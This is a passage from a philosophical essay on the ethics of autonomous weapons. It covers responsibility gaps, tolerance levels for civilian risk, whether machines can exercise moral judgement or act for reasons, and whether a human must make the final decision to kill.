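Robillard also describes a machine that is not an agent as a kind of institution in physical form. He sees no moral difference between a decision procedure run by software and one run by an office full of workers. The comparison is useful but does not remove the gap, because institutions have gaps too. Three officers might vote separately on whether a building is a military target and whether the likely civilian harm is acceptable. The first says yes to both questions, the second only to the target, and the third only to the harm. Each question gets two votes out of three, so the strike goes ahead, although two of the officers think it is wrong. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reviews mathematical work on such group decisions. One result, by Matthew Braham and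 Martin van Hees, is that a procedure that avoids gaps and also avoids what they call the fragmentation of responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome.

This supports the thesis that autonomous weapons pose no special problem more than it supports Robillard. If committees of conscientious people can produce wrongful killings for which no individual is responsible, such gaps in responsibility are not unique to machines. We tolerate committees, though we also try to design them so that someone signs the order.

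### Child soldiers and bridges

The most thorough reply to Sparrow comes from Simpson and Müller, who begin with his comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers. They agree that sometimes nobody is fully responsible when a child kills. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, then nobody was fully responsible for his death. But when child soldiers abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa killed people, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who armed and drilled the children were responsible.

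Kony's evil aims are not the only reason he is responsible for what his child soldiers did. It is negligent to give children tools that need adult skill and judgement, even for a permissible task, and negligent people are responsible for the results. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and stays at home cannot excuse himself by saying that she could almost drive. Simpson and Müller argue that, in the same way, a robot's near-autonomy does not excuse the generals and politicians who send it.

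This argument deals well with a commander who sends a machine unfit for the task, but it does not settle the case of a machine that has passed every reasonable test. If the machine attacks the wrong people less often than trained soldiers do, sending it does not look negligent, and the comparison with Kony no longer applies. Sparrow anticipated this when he remarked that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height.

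Simpson and Müller use an engineering analogy for reliable machines. An engineer has to design and build a bridge that is strong enough, an official has to inspect it, and drivers have to obey the posted limits. "Strong enough" means the bridge meets its tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality or law requires of an engineered system. People set this level by weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against its value, the harm a collapse would do, and who would suffer that harm. The specification might require the bridge to last 100 years, carry vehicles of up to five tons, and survive a moderate earthquake.

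If a bridge falls because a driver takes a seven-ton truck across it, the driver is responsible. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But suppose a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge and kills people. Building a bridge to withstand that flood would have taken money from better uses, so nobody had a duty to do it, and nobody is at fault for the deaths, terrible as they are.

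With some products, we cannot tell from a single failure whether the product met its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller's example is the malaria drug mefloquine. Suppose the drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. When one patient hallucinates, we cannot tell whether the drug is within that limit until we know how many others have taken it and how many of them hallucinated. The company is still responsible in a sense, since it knowingly sells a drug that harms some people, and it may owe them compensation. But it is not blameworthy if the drug is worth having and meets the required standard.

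Simpson and Müller treat weapons the same way. Public authorities must set a tolerance level for attacks on civilians, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions the authorities approved it for. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the civilians who die as a result. But if the standard permits, say, one civilian attacked for every hundred combatants, some civilians will die even if everyone does their duty, and nobody will be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller call this a blameworthiness gap and accept it.

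They accept that the dead civilians had rights, and they borrow the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which can be permissible, and violating it, which cannot. If a bystander diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, the bystander infringes that one worker's right to life but, on the usual view, does not violate it. The civilians in the permitted margin would be like that worker. A society could avoid the gap by making the tolerance level strict, so that someone is to blame for every failure. The main question is then whether morality demands this for weapons.

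The drug comparison implies that when a weapon kills a farmer, investigators may be unable to tell from that one death whether the weapon was performing acceptably, an uncomfortable consequence that Simpson and Müller do not pursue. The investigators would need the record of every weapon of that model. Testers would have to see about 300 realistic attacks without a wrongful one before they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of wrongful attacks was below one in a hundred. If an army uses the weapon only a few dozen times in a war, nobody may ever know whether the farmer's death fell within the acceptable margin.

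Neither half of the reply clearly covers Sparrow's original case, in which the aircraft seems to have acquired goals of its own, such as revenge. Simpson and Müller apply the tolerance level to machines whose goals the programmers have fixed. If Sparrow's aircraft also had an excellent record, its commander would not obviously be negligent, and a killing done out of revenge is not much like a bridge failing in a flood. Simpson and Müller could say that it is negligent to arm any machine that can revise its own goals, however well it has behaved so far. I find no better answer, and it amounts to agreeing with Sparrow about that type of machine.

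### What a careful commander answers for

Even if nobody is to blame for the farmer's death, someone may still have to answer for it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander does, because she controls the risk but not the particular killing. On his strict definition, someone controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations when she gives an order, and would not happen when she does not.

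Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol a large area and attack legitimate targets, then loses contact with it. She does not control whether it bombs a particular truck, because the same order could easily have led it to bomb another truck, or none. But she does control whether there is any danger of its bombing something, because that danger would not exist without her order.

To show that this is enough for responsibility, Himmelreich imagines a killer whose machine randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Because the commander, unlike the killer, means well, Himmelreich adds a second example, in which the leader of a mountain rescue sends out rangers to save a climber, knowing that it is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have been right to try, but she still has to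 explain her decision and perhaps apologise to the ranger's family.

This argument is persuasive but limited. The commander controls only a very minimal outcome, which Himmelreich describes as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed". That will be true of any mission she orders, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether to send the weapon. The killer with two captives controls something much worse, since he makes certain that an innocent person dies. The argument addresses only control, but responsibility also seems to require that a person knew, or should have known, about the danger.

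Sparrow could accept that the commander must answer for taking the risk and still ask who answers for the bombing. Whether this is a separate question depends on what responsibility is for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that much of this debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, especially over the importance of attitudes such as resentment. If responsibility is mainly about who deserves resentment and punishment, nobody is responsible when the commander was careful, but if it is mainly about who owes an explanation, she clearly is. Sparrow's first step appeals to both ideas, since he wants trials for war criminals and reasons for grieving relatives. The commander can tell the relatives why she sent the machine but not why it attacked this man, just as she could not tell them why a stray shell hit him.

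Others hold the people who deploy the weapon responsible. Wood (2024) writes that in almost all cases some human is "ultimately and obviously responsible" for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs by itself once someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they only ran a program that was built to adapt. But he grants that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible for a faulty car. Starting a process is not enough to make someone responsible for every result. Wood's claim about everything that follows is therefore too broad, and it would make a careful commander as responsible as a reckless one.

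The law of war faces a similar difficulty, because most war crimes require a guilty mind, which a machine does not have. The treaty that governs the International Criminal Court does hold commanders criminally responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to stop. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that this rule helps less than it seems to, because a machine that acts in a fraction of a second may give no sign beforehand that the commander should have noticed. The paper cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's alternative of "war torts", under which the state pays for the harm without anyone having to prove a crime. This would compensate the farmer's family, but it may not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to be responsible. The paper also notes that a government could keep all the records needed to establish responsibility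 and never show them to the public.

If nobody else is available, blame may fall on whoever was closest. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper about people who work with drone swarms in emergencies, borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure of the larger system. This is the injustice to the officer that Sparrow feared. The paper also distinguishes four things that may be missing together: someone to blame, someone who can explain the decision, an explanation from public bodies to citizens, and someone able and motivated to prevent the harm. Good regulation could supply the last three even where the first is missing. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control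 misalignments".

Suppose that some responsibility gaps remain. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the pessimists to say exactly when they occur and why they should worry us. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that anyone who understands the two words already knows that a responsibility gap is bad, just as it makes no sense to speak of calamities that bother nobody. This doesn't settle the question, because we could describe the same deaths neutrally, as deaths for which nobody is to blame, and ask whether they are worse than other deaths. The example of the bridge in the flood suggests that sometimes they are not.

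Suppose a town must choose between two forces. The first would wrongly kill fifty civilians, with a soldier to blame for each death, and the second would wrongly kill ten, with nobody to blame. It would be strange to choose the first so that someone could be put on trial. Sparrow's argument gives some reason to oppose weapons that leave nobody responsible, but it is hard to believe that this reason outweighs forty lives. Much therefore depends on whether the weapons reduce the danger, and for whom.

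### The risk to civilians

Simpson and Müller think that this is the crucial moral issue. They compare two risks. The first, r1, is the risk that civilians in the enemy country face of being unjustly killed by an all-human force. The second, r2, is the same civilians' risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. They set two conditions for using the weapons:

- r2 must be lower than r1.
- r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible.

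A weapon that meets the first condition can still fail the second. If an army could halve its weapons' errors with a better sensor but does not fit one, the weapons are impermissible even though they are safer than soldiers. Both conditions are necessary, and Simpson and Müller do not claim that together they are sufficient.

Simpson and Müller have to answer an argument that no errors are acceptable, because civilians in the enemy country have not agreed to the new risk and seem to gain nothing from it. The army that sends the robots, however, protects its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller compare this to a world like that of *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads own cars and Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. In that world, it seems that someone is to blame whenever a Toad runs someone over.

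This argument rests on the idea that lowering the total number of deaths is not enough to justify imposing a risk. The philosopher James Lenman holds that people who impose risks must take precautions for the safety of each person affected and must be able to justify their actions to each of them. He compares two policies, E and F, for a population of 20 million in which everyone starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. Simpson and Müller add two more, G and H.

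| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 20 million at 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 20 million at 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million at 1 in 19 million; 1 million at 1 in 100,000 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | 10 million at no risk; 10 million at 1 in 1 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| H | 20 million at 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more lives than E, but only by making one million people five times less safe than they were to begin with. They could reasonably object that others are made safer by putting them in more danger. Nobody could make this objection under G, which removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, to the same level as under E. So G is at least as good as E for everyone. H leads to as many deaths as G but spreads the risk equally, so it is fairer if it is available.

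Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons which satisfy r2 < r1 are like policy G, because they leave the soldiers who stay at home with no risk and reduce the risk to the enemy's civilians without eliminating it. Policy H is not available, since the technology protects the soldiers completely but the civilians only in part. Rejecting G because its benefits are unequal would leave the civilians in greater danger for the sake of equality. Simpson and Müller therefore conclude that the tolerance level need not be strict, and that some civilian deaths can be nobody's fault.

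They consider another reason for strictness. People may dread being hunted by a machine so much that they would accept a higher risk of being killed by a human. They expect this feeling to fade as robots become familiar, as reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did. That is a guess about people who mostly live far from any war. If it is wrong, a lower r2 does not clearly benefit the civilians who have to live under the machines.

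### When the average hides a loser

The comparison with G works only if the risk falls for every group of civilians, and the average risk can fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose a million civilians live in a war zone, and an all-human force would kill 10 in every 100,000, or 100 people. A new weapon cuts the rate to 4 per 100,000 for 900,000 of them. The other 100,000 are herders who carry rifles to protect their animals, and the weapon often misidentifies them as fighters, so their rate rises to 20 per 100,000. The weapon kills 36 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Total deaths fall from 100 to 56, so the average risk falls by almost half, but the herders' risk doubles, which is the pattern of policy F.

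Simpson and Müller write of r1 and r2 as if all the civilians on one side faced the same risk. But they also accept that a policy has to be justifiable to each person, so the condition should be that r2 is lower than r1 for each group whose risk differs. The invented weapon fails this condition, though there may be an easy remedy. If the army uses the weapon only where the herders do not live and sends soldiers to the herders' district, 36 people die in the first group and 10 in the second. The total is 46 deaths instead of 56, and nobody is worse off than before.

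A defender might argue that every civilian had reason to welcome the weapon because, before anyone knew which group it would misidentify, each faced an expected risk of 5.6 per 100,000. This argument is fair for errors that nobody could have predicted, but it would be a poor excuse for a government that could have tested the weapon on people who look like herders and chose not to. A regulator applying the risk condition has to ask for error rates by group and by place.

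The number of attacks also matters. Imagine that soldiers carry out 200 raids and kill one civilian in every 20 raids, or 10 in total. Machines kill only one in every 50 raids, but because they are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, the army now carries out 1,000 raids and kills 20 civilians. Simpson and Müller define r2 to cover everything the force does, so this army fails the condition. Tests on a range measure errors per attack and cannot show how many attacks there will be. Simpson and Müller recognise a larger form of the problem, that the weapons may make going to war too easy. They call it serious but leave it out of their two conditions.

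### Compared with what?

Simpson and Müller defend r1 as the baseline with another engineering example. A council builds a dam to protect villagers in a valley from floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if that risk is smaller than the risk they faced from floods. The council does not cause the floods, however, whereas an army that says its robots are safer than its infantry is comparing two dangers that it would itself create. If the army had no right to send the infantry, the comparison cannot justify sending the robots, just as a burglar cannot justify carrying a knife by saying he would otherwise have brought a gun. The condition therefore makes sense only for attacks that would be permissible with human soldiers, and for those attacks the comparison with the dam is reasonable.

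A harder problem concerns soldiers' safety. Suppose that soldiers alone would kill 10 civilians per 100,000, and machines alone would kill 6. If the army sent soldiers to stand near each target and confirm it before the machine fired, the figure would fall to 3, but some of the soldiers would die. It is unclear whether the second condition requires this, because sending soldiers is feasible but is not an improvement in technology. If the condition does require it, armies may have to give up much of the protection that made them want the machines. If it does not, the army is accepting three more civilian deaths per 100,000 to protect its soldiers. Simpson and Müller say that soldiers may not reduce their own risk by increasing the risk to civilians on the other side. The army could answer that it has not increased that risk, since 6 is lower than 10. Whether that answer is good enough depends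 on whether we compare the machines with the old way of fighting or with the best way now available. I think the reasons behind their second condition favour the latter.

The same comparison can count against an army that refuses to use the machines. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that responsibility stays with the humans who decide when and how to use force. But he adds that a commander who turns down AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm may also have dirty hands, in the philosopher Michael Walzer's sense of being morally stained by a choice between evils. A commander who knowingly uses a human process that is worse at telling civilians from combatants, because it is more familiar, has to answer for the additional deaths.

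How often she will face that choice is an empirical question. Simpson and Müller think some autonomous weapons will meet their conditions, most obviously those used underwater, in space, in air combat and in nearly uninhabited country, where civilians are few or easy to recognise. Roboticists disagree about the other cases. Ronald Arkin expects r2 to be lower than r1, while Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. Because the people at risk cannot consent, Simpson and Müller hold that governments must set the tolerance level publicly and license each model only after thorough testing, a position they summarise as "Regulate; don't ban". But the government licensing a weapon will usually be the one that wants it, and the civilians whose risk it must estimate live abroad and cannot vote in its elections.

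## Whether machines can judge morally and act for the right reasons

An autonomous weapon might meet both of Simpson and Müller's conditions on the risk to civilians and still be wrong to use. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) give two objections that are meant to hold however much the technology improves. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The second is that even a machine that never erred would not act for reasons, and killing is right only when done for the right reasons. They have in mind machines that are more sophisticated than a ship's defence gun but still too narrow to play chess or hold a conversation. The makers of these machines may be unable to explain how they choose targets.

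### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs the first objection in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second step, Purves and colleagues rely partly on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that any moral code, however carefully drawn up, will seem wrong to us in some cases if we apply it mechanically. For example, soldiers must not fire on anyone who has surrendered, but a man waving a white cloth may be hiding a grenade, and a wounded man may be unable to raise his hands. We can add a clause for each case, but the new clauses will need exceptions too. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles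 are part of moral judgement at all.

One can accept the second step and still hold a moral theory. John Stuart Mill believed in a single supreme principle but thought that every practical rule needs exceptions. Brad Hooker, who judges acts by the best set of rules, says it can take sensitivity and imagination to see whether a rule applies.

Purves and colleagues leave open whether moral judgement requires conscious experience, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts about cases until they fit together. They doubt that a programmed computer could have any of these, and cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

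They call this objection non-contingent because, if it is true, it is true of every machine anyone will ever build. But like Ramos's objection about close combat, it is contingent, because it amounts to a prediction that engineers will never build a machine that makes no moral mistakes.

Even if machines can never judge morally, that defect may matter less than a soldier's defects. Purves and colleagues distinguish three types of mistake. A weapon makes an empirical mistake if it takes a broom for a rifle, a moral mistake if it sees the facts correctly but draws the wrong moral conclusion, and a practical mistake if it reaches the right decision but fires too late. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. In a hypothetical case from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time because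 he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. It would be hard to justify sending the soldier merely because his errors are not moral ones. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* likewise argues that a machine need only do better than the average soldier, not be morally perfect.

### Machines that learn from examples

The first step of the argument has held up less well than the second. As Philosophical Disquisitions pointed out in 2015, programmers can have a machine work out its own principles from a large set of cases. Most advanced AI now learns from examples. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, observes that some existing systems already use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, without concluding that they really possess those concepts. Programmers did not first have to give these systems an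 exhaustive list of moral principles.

Purves and colleagues could answer that a trained network still follows instructions, since it only multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. That is true, but this reply changes what "codifiable" means. McDowell and Dancy were writing about principles that a person could state and apply. They did not show that no calculation, however large, could match a good judge's verdicts. If "codifiable" has their narrow meaning, the first step is false, because a machine can learn to make judgements that nobody can state as principles. If it covers anything a computer could calculate, the second step needs a much stronger defence than McDowell or Dancy provides. A computer might one day simulate a whole human brain, for instance, without needing a moral code.

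MacIntosh also thinks that a robot could acquire moral expertise by copying our "unsystematised moral reflexes", even if none of us can say what procedure we follow. He adds that we can describe more of morality than we suppose, since legal codes, medical ethics and military rules of engagement are rules of thumb that usually lead those who follow them to act defensibly. Where nobody can state the right answer, he suggests, there may not be one yet, because people partly make morality up as they go along.

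The reply about learning is stronger than the one about rules of thumb. MacIntosh himself says in a footnote that morality can, under some conditions, require people to break any given professional code, which is close to McDowell's point. Rules of thumb are good enough where exceptions are rare and someone can correct mistakes, as when a tax office refunds a payment it took in error. An army cannot correct a mistaken killing in this way.

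Training a weapon on examples is also risky, because it may learn the wrong rule. Suppose engineers train one on 10,000 recorded surrenders, and in nearly all of them the soldiers raise their hands. The weapon may learn to spare people with raised hands, and then fire on a man who is trying to surrender but cannot raise his broken arms. A soldier who understands why armies accept surrender would recognise the attempt. The engineers could add examples of injured soldiers, but they cannot read through the network to find what other wrong rules it has learned. This is a strong reason to distrust such a weapon, but it would no longer apply if engineers could show that the weapon had learned the right rule.

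### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

The second objection applies even if machines make no mistakes. Just war theory traditionally requires a state to have a just cause and to fight for the sake of that cause. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement of right intention from leaders to soldiers, arguing that soldiers must act for the right reasons whenever they decide to kill.

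Purves and colleagues support this with the case of a racist soldier. He hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. An army made up mostly of that group invades his country, so he enlists in a just war of defence. He attacks only legitimate targets and never causes disproportionate harm, but he kills each enemy out of hatred. They expect us to find something wrong with sending him, even though a better man would have killed the same people. If we do, we must think that a soldier's reasons matter as well as the results.

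A machine does not hate anyone, so Purves and colleagues add a second case, in which a sociopath fights in the same kind of war. He gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he never treats the harm an act would cause as a reason against it. He enlists, perhaps because he loves following orders, and keeps to the rules of war. He is effective because the deaths do not trouble him. The case is meant to show that a soldier can be objectionable simply because he lacks good reasons for acting, even if he has no bad ones. They argue that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

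Purves and colleagues argue that a machine has no reasons at all, drawing on two common accounts of acting for a reason. On one, people act for a reason when a belief and a desire move them, as when someone opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes this will let it in. On the other, they act for a reason when they treat some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues deny that a machine can have the attitudes either account requires. They disagree here with Sparrow, who imagines a robot pilot that bombs prisoners for reasons of its own.

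They claim only a pro tanto reason against deploying the weapons, although *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, describes them as arguing that deployment is impermissible. The reason could be outweighed, for example, if the machine made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers do. The two cases don't show how many lives would have to be saved to outweigh it, because in both the results are the same whoever fights.

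It is also hard to react to the cases as described. We are told that the racist will follow the rules, but few officers would trust him in a village where the group he hates lives. Some of our unease may come from this distrust, which would be a worry about results after all.

*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) argues that Purves and colleagues confuse what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. If a man pulls a child out of a canal only to impress his girlfriend, we may think less of him, but he was right to do it. To support the opposing view, Purves and colleagues give the example of someone giving Mary flowers, which is generous if done to cheer her up but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous. This shows that reasons can change what kind of act someone performs, but it does not settle whether the act is permissible. A gunner defending a town, for example, does not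 have to be generous to the enemy.

MacIntosh suggests that if a killing is necessary, it may be better for the killer to do it coldly and without guilt. Purves and colleagues grant that machines and sociopaths would escape the psychological harm that hard choices do to soldiers, but they do not think this is enough to make either preferable. They also accept that armies cannot screen out every sociopath, but they see an important difference between expecting a few to get in and adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight.

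Soldiers do not always kill for the right reasons either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 justified killings, 90 for the right reasons and 10 out of hatred. Machines would carry out all 100 for no reason. If right killing requires right reasons, the soldiers fall short 10 times and the machines 100 times. Young must therefore hold that killing from hatred is much worse than killing without reasons, which may be true but is not obvious. Young's other argument, that the machines could preserve human life, is stronger, because Purves and colleagues already accept that saving lives can outweigh their objection.

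### Whose reasons count?

Dombrovszki thinks the objection is mistaken about whose reasons matter. He finds it plausible that only commanders need the right intention when they give orders, because they are responsible for what their forces do. Developers leave moral sense out of a weapon on purpose, so that it follows directions precisely, and he calls its resemblance to a sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". Purves and colleagues reply to a similar point by comparing soldiers to police officers, whose intentions we care about even when they are on official duty. This is a good reply about soldiers and police officers, who have intentions of their own, but it does not show that a weapon must have them too.

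Suppose an officer releases an autonomous weapon to stop a column of tanks from shelling a town. She does not know which crews it will kill, but her reason applies to every crew, since they are all attacking the town. It is hard to see what would be gained if the weapon also had reasons of its own.

An officer's reasons for an attack are less satisfactory if the weapon has learned for itself what a fighter looks like. She may be unable to say why it attacked one man and not another. Her only reason for accepting his death is then that the people it selects are usually fighters. Officers already fire at unseen targets on a scout's report, but a scout can explain why he thinks a man is a fighter. Even if the weapon identified fighters more accurately than the scout, the officer would still know less about why this man was killed.

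Purves and colleagues also face a difficulty about whether the weapon decides anything. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines do not decide, choose or act, and only execute processes. Purves and colleagues come close to this view when they admit that asking what a driverless car should do in a crash may sound as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. If a weapon is like an avalanche, it makes no decisions and so needs no reasons, and only the reasons of the people who released it count. If it does decide, Purves and colleagues have to explain how it can choose between people without any reasons. Robillard presses this dilemma against them, as he does against Sparrow.

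Purves and colleagues think a land mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would raise an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons. They think its greater accuracy might outweigh this objection. But if a minefield kills four soldiers and six farmers, and a smart one would have killed only the same four soldiers, it is strange to suppose that sparing the farmers introduces a moral objection to killing the soldiers. The smart mine sorts people more finely than a pressure plate does, and Purves and colleagues need to explain why finer sorting amounts to choosing.

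Critics of autonomous weapons could drop the claim that the weapon needs reasons and say instead that an army owes it to each person it kills to have a human consider the reasons for and against that death. This avoids the puzzle about machine choice. But it also condemns ordinary mines, and artillery that shells a crossroads at night without anyone considering who is there, so the objection is no longer specific to autonomous weapons. Purves and colleagues are at least willing to extend their own objection to driverless cars if their distinction between cars and weapons fails.

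### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

The comparison with the sociopath would not apply to a weapon that could act for moral reasons. Many philosophers think no machine could do so, because it would not be conscious. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that they cannot respond to reasons because they feel nothing. Raffaele Rodogno holds that nobody can understand moral wrongness without experiencing moral emotions.

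Semler argues that a moral agent need not have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as the way a burn hurts. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of its mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. A creature with only access consciousness would snatch its hand from a hot stove and scream, but feel no pain.

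Semler then says that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and understand morality, and argues that each of these is possible without feeling. Intentional action, for instance, requires beliefs and desires. In one example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief does not feel like anything. Similarly, Thea may want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it.

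Kaitlyn and Thea each hold a belief without any feeling, but they feel many other things, so their cases do not show that something that has never felt anything could have beliefs. Semler uses the leading theories of belief to argue that it could. Functionalism, for instance, defines a belief by its causes and effects, and a machine might in principle satisfy that definition. Critics therefore have to reject such theories or argue that morality is a special case. A machine might know that burns make people scream and leave them disabled, and treat this as a strong reason not to use fire near them. Rodogno's view implies that it would still not understand why burning people is wrong.

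MacIntosh describes a simpler substitute for sympathy, a disposition to avoid a goal more strongly the more pursuing it would frustrate other people's goals. He thinks engineers could build this without giving machines feelings, though he doubts that an unfeeling machine could be a full moral agent. Even so, such a machine would differ from the sociopathic soldier in the way that was supposed to matter, because harm to other people would count as a reason against its acts.

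These arguments do not show that the weapons now in service can judge morally. Israel's Harpy, for example, has no concept of harm, and Semler argues only that an unconscious moral agent is possible. Purves and colleagues warn that if anyone does build an excellent artificial moral agent, we might be obliged to hand over all our moral decisions to it, in peace as well as in war.

### Judgement when the machine is opaque

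Wood and Rebera ask how people can responsibly use machines that lack moral judgement. They focus on opaque systems, in which nobody can see how an input leads to an output. In one example, a security service's software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and does nothing. If the same software controlled an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, it could kill that person. Limiting where the weapon may operate might not prevent this, because its users may not know which mistakes to guard against.

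Their remedy is to train the people who deploy such systems in practical judgement and good character, and to make sure they know enough about what the systems do. They also treat judgement as something that can run out, so an officer reviewing her fiftieth strike of the night may be a much poorer safeguard than she was at the first.

Wood and Rebera hold that human judgement cannot be codified, because otherwise engineers could have coded it into the machines and probably would have. This argument is weak, since machines learned to recognise faces from examples even though engineers could not write down how to do it. But even if the argument fails, users have to supply good judgement for any machine that lacks it.

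A person who releases an autonomous weapon cannot judge in advance everything that may matter. Wood and Rebera point out that a targeting system may correctly identify lawful targets and still miss reasons not to attack them. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, partly because of the trousers. On most views, shooting the man would have wronged nobody, so a weapon that killed him would not have malfunctioned. But an officer who had released it an hour earlier would not have seen that he was half dressed, and so could not have taken it into account.

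## Whether a human must make the final decision to kill

Orwell spared the half-dressed soldier because he was looking at the man when he had to decide whether to fire. In her 2014 chapter *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the legal scholar O'Connell argues that a human being must make the ultimate decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact", so that every killing leaves room for a judgement like Orwell's.

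### The argument from reconsideration

O'Connell starts from the idea that people may kill only when it is necessary to protect human life. A soldier who has a legal right to kill must still decide, as a matter of conscience, whether to use it, and in rare cases conscience may require people to defy the law. She thinks computers may well learn to do what experienced military lawyers do now, but conscience, common sense and intuition seem to her impossible to program. Even if someone did program them, she would not let a machine make the decision to kill, because nobody could hold the machine accountable.

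Two other lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, argued that humans always have a part in the decision because they build and program the weapons. O'Connell answers that someone who programmed a computer months or years earlier has no meaningful part in the killing. For example, an enemy platoon that threatens a convoy at noon may have fled by dusk, and killing it would then no longer be necessary.

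In a later essay, *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell defends legal principles that rest on fundamental moral ones and that governments may not reinterpret to suit new weapons. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also oppose autonomous weapons, even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than humans do. Heller (2023) complains that such critics imagine a clear-sighted, rational soldier who does not exist.

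In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh replies to O'Connell that a human need not make the final decision. He compares the human check to the last phone call to a state governor, who may still stop an execution. He argues that such a check can do great harm, even though it seems harmless and might prevent a terrible mistake. We would choose a good robot that would not kill someone undeserving over a bad human who would. He concludes that we should want "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

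The example shows that other considerations can outweigh human control, but not that human control is worthless, because we choose the robot already knowing that it will act rightly. A commander seldom knows this beforehand. Some person or machine has to call off a strike that would be wrong, and keeping someone able to do so is one way to guard against mistakes.

### When it is better not to reconsider

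MacIntosh assumes a commander with good aims who chooses whatever has the highest expected moral value. He states this standard in words, and as a formula it is:

EMV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is one of its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if she takes the action, and V(o) is how morally good or bad the outcome is. The sum covers every possible outcome. Suppose a weapon has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a rocket launcher, which she values at +10, and a 10 per cent chance of hitting a farmhouse instead, which she values at −50. Releasing the weapon has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4, so it is better than doing nothing, which she values at 0.

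MacIntosh then describes situations in which a commander does better by this standard if she does not reconsider. In the simplest, she sees the facts, and right and wrong, most clearly when she makes her plan. Later she may be confused, frightened or tempted to give up, so she should trust her earlier judgement. This argument is convincing for a plan that staff have worked on for a week and an officer might abandon in panic. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches a valley for six hours, because by the end an observer could tell the commander more about the valley than she knew at launch. MacIntosh accepts that she should recall the weapon if she learns that it will kill many more people than she expected.

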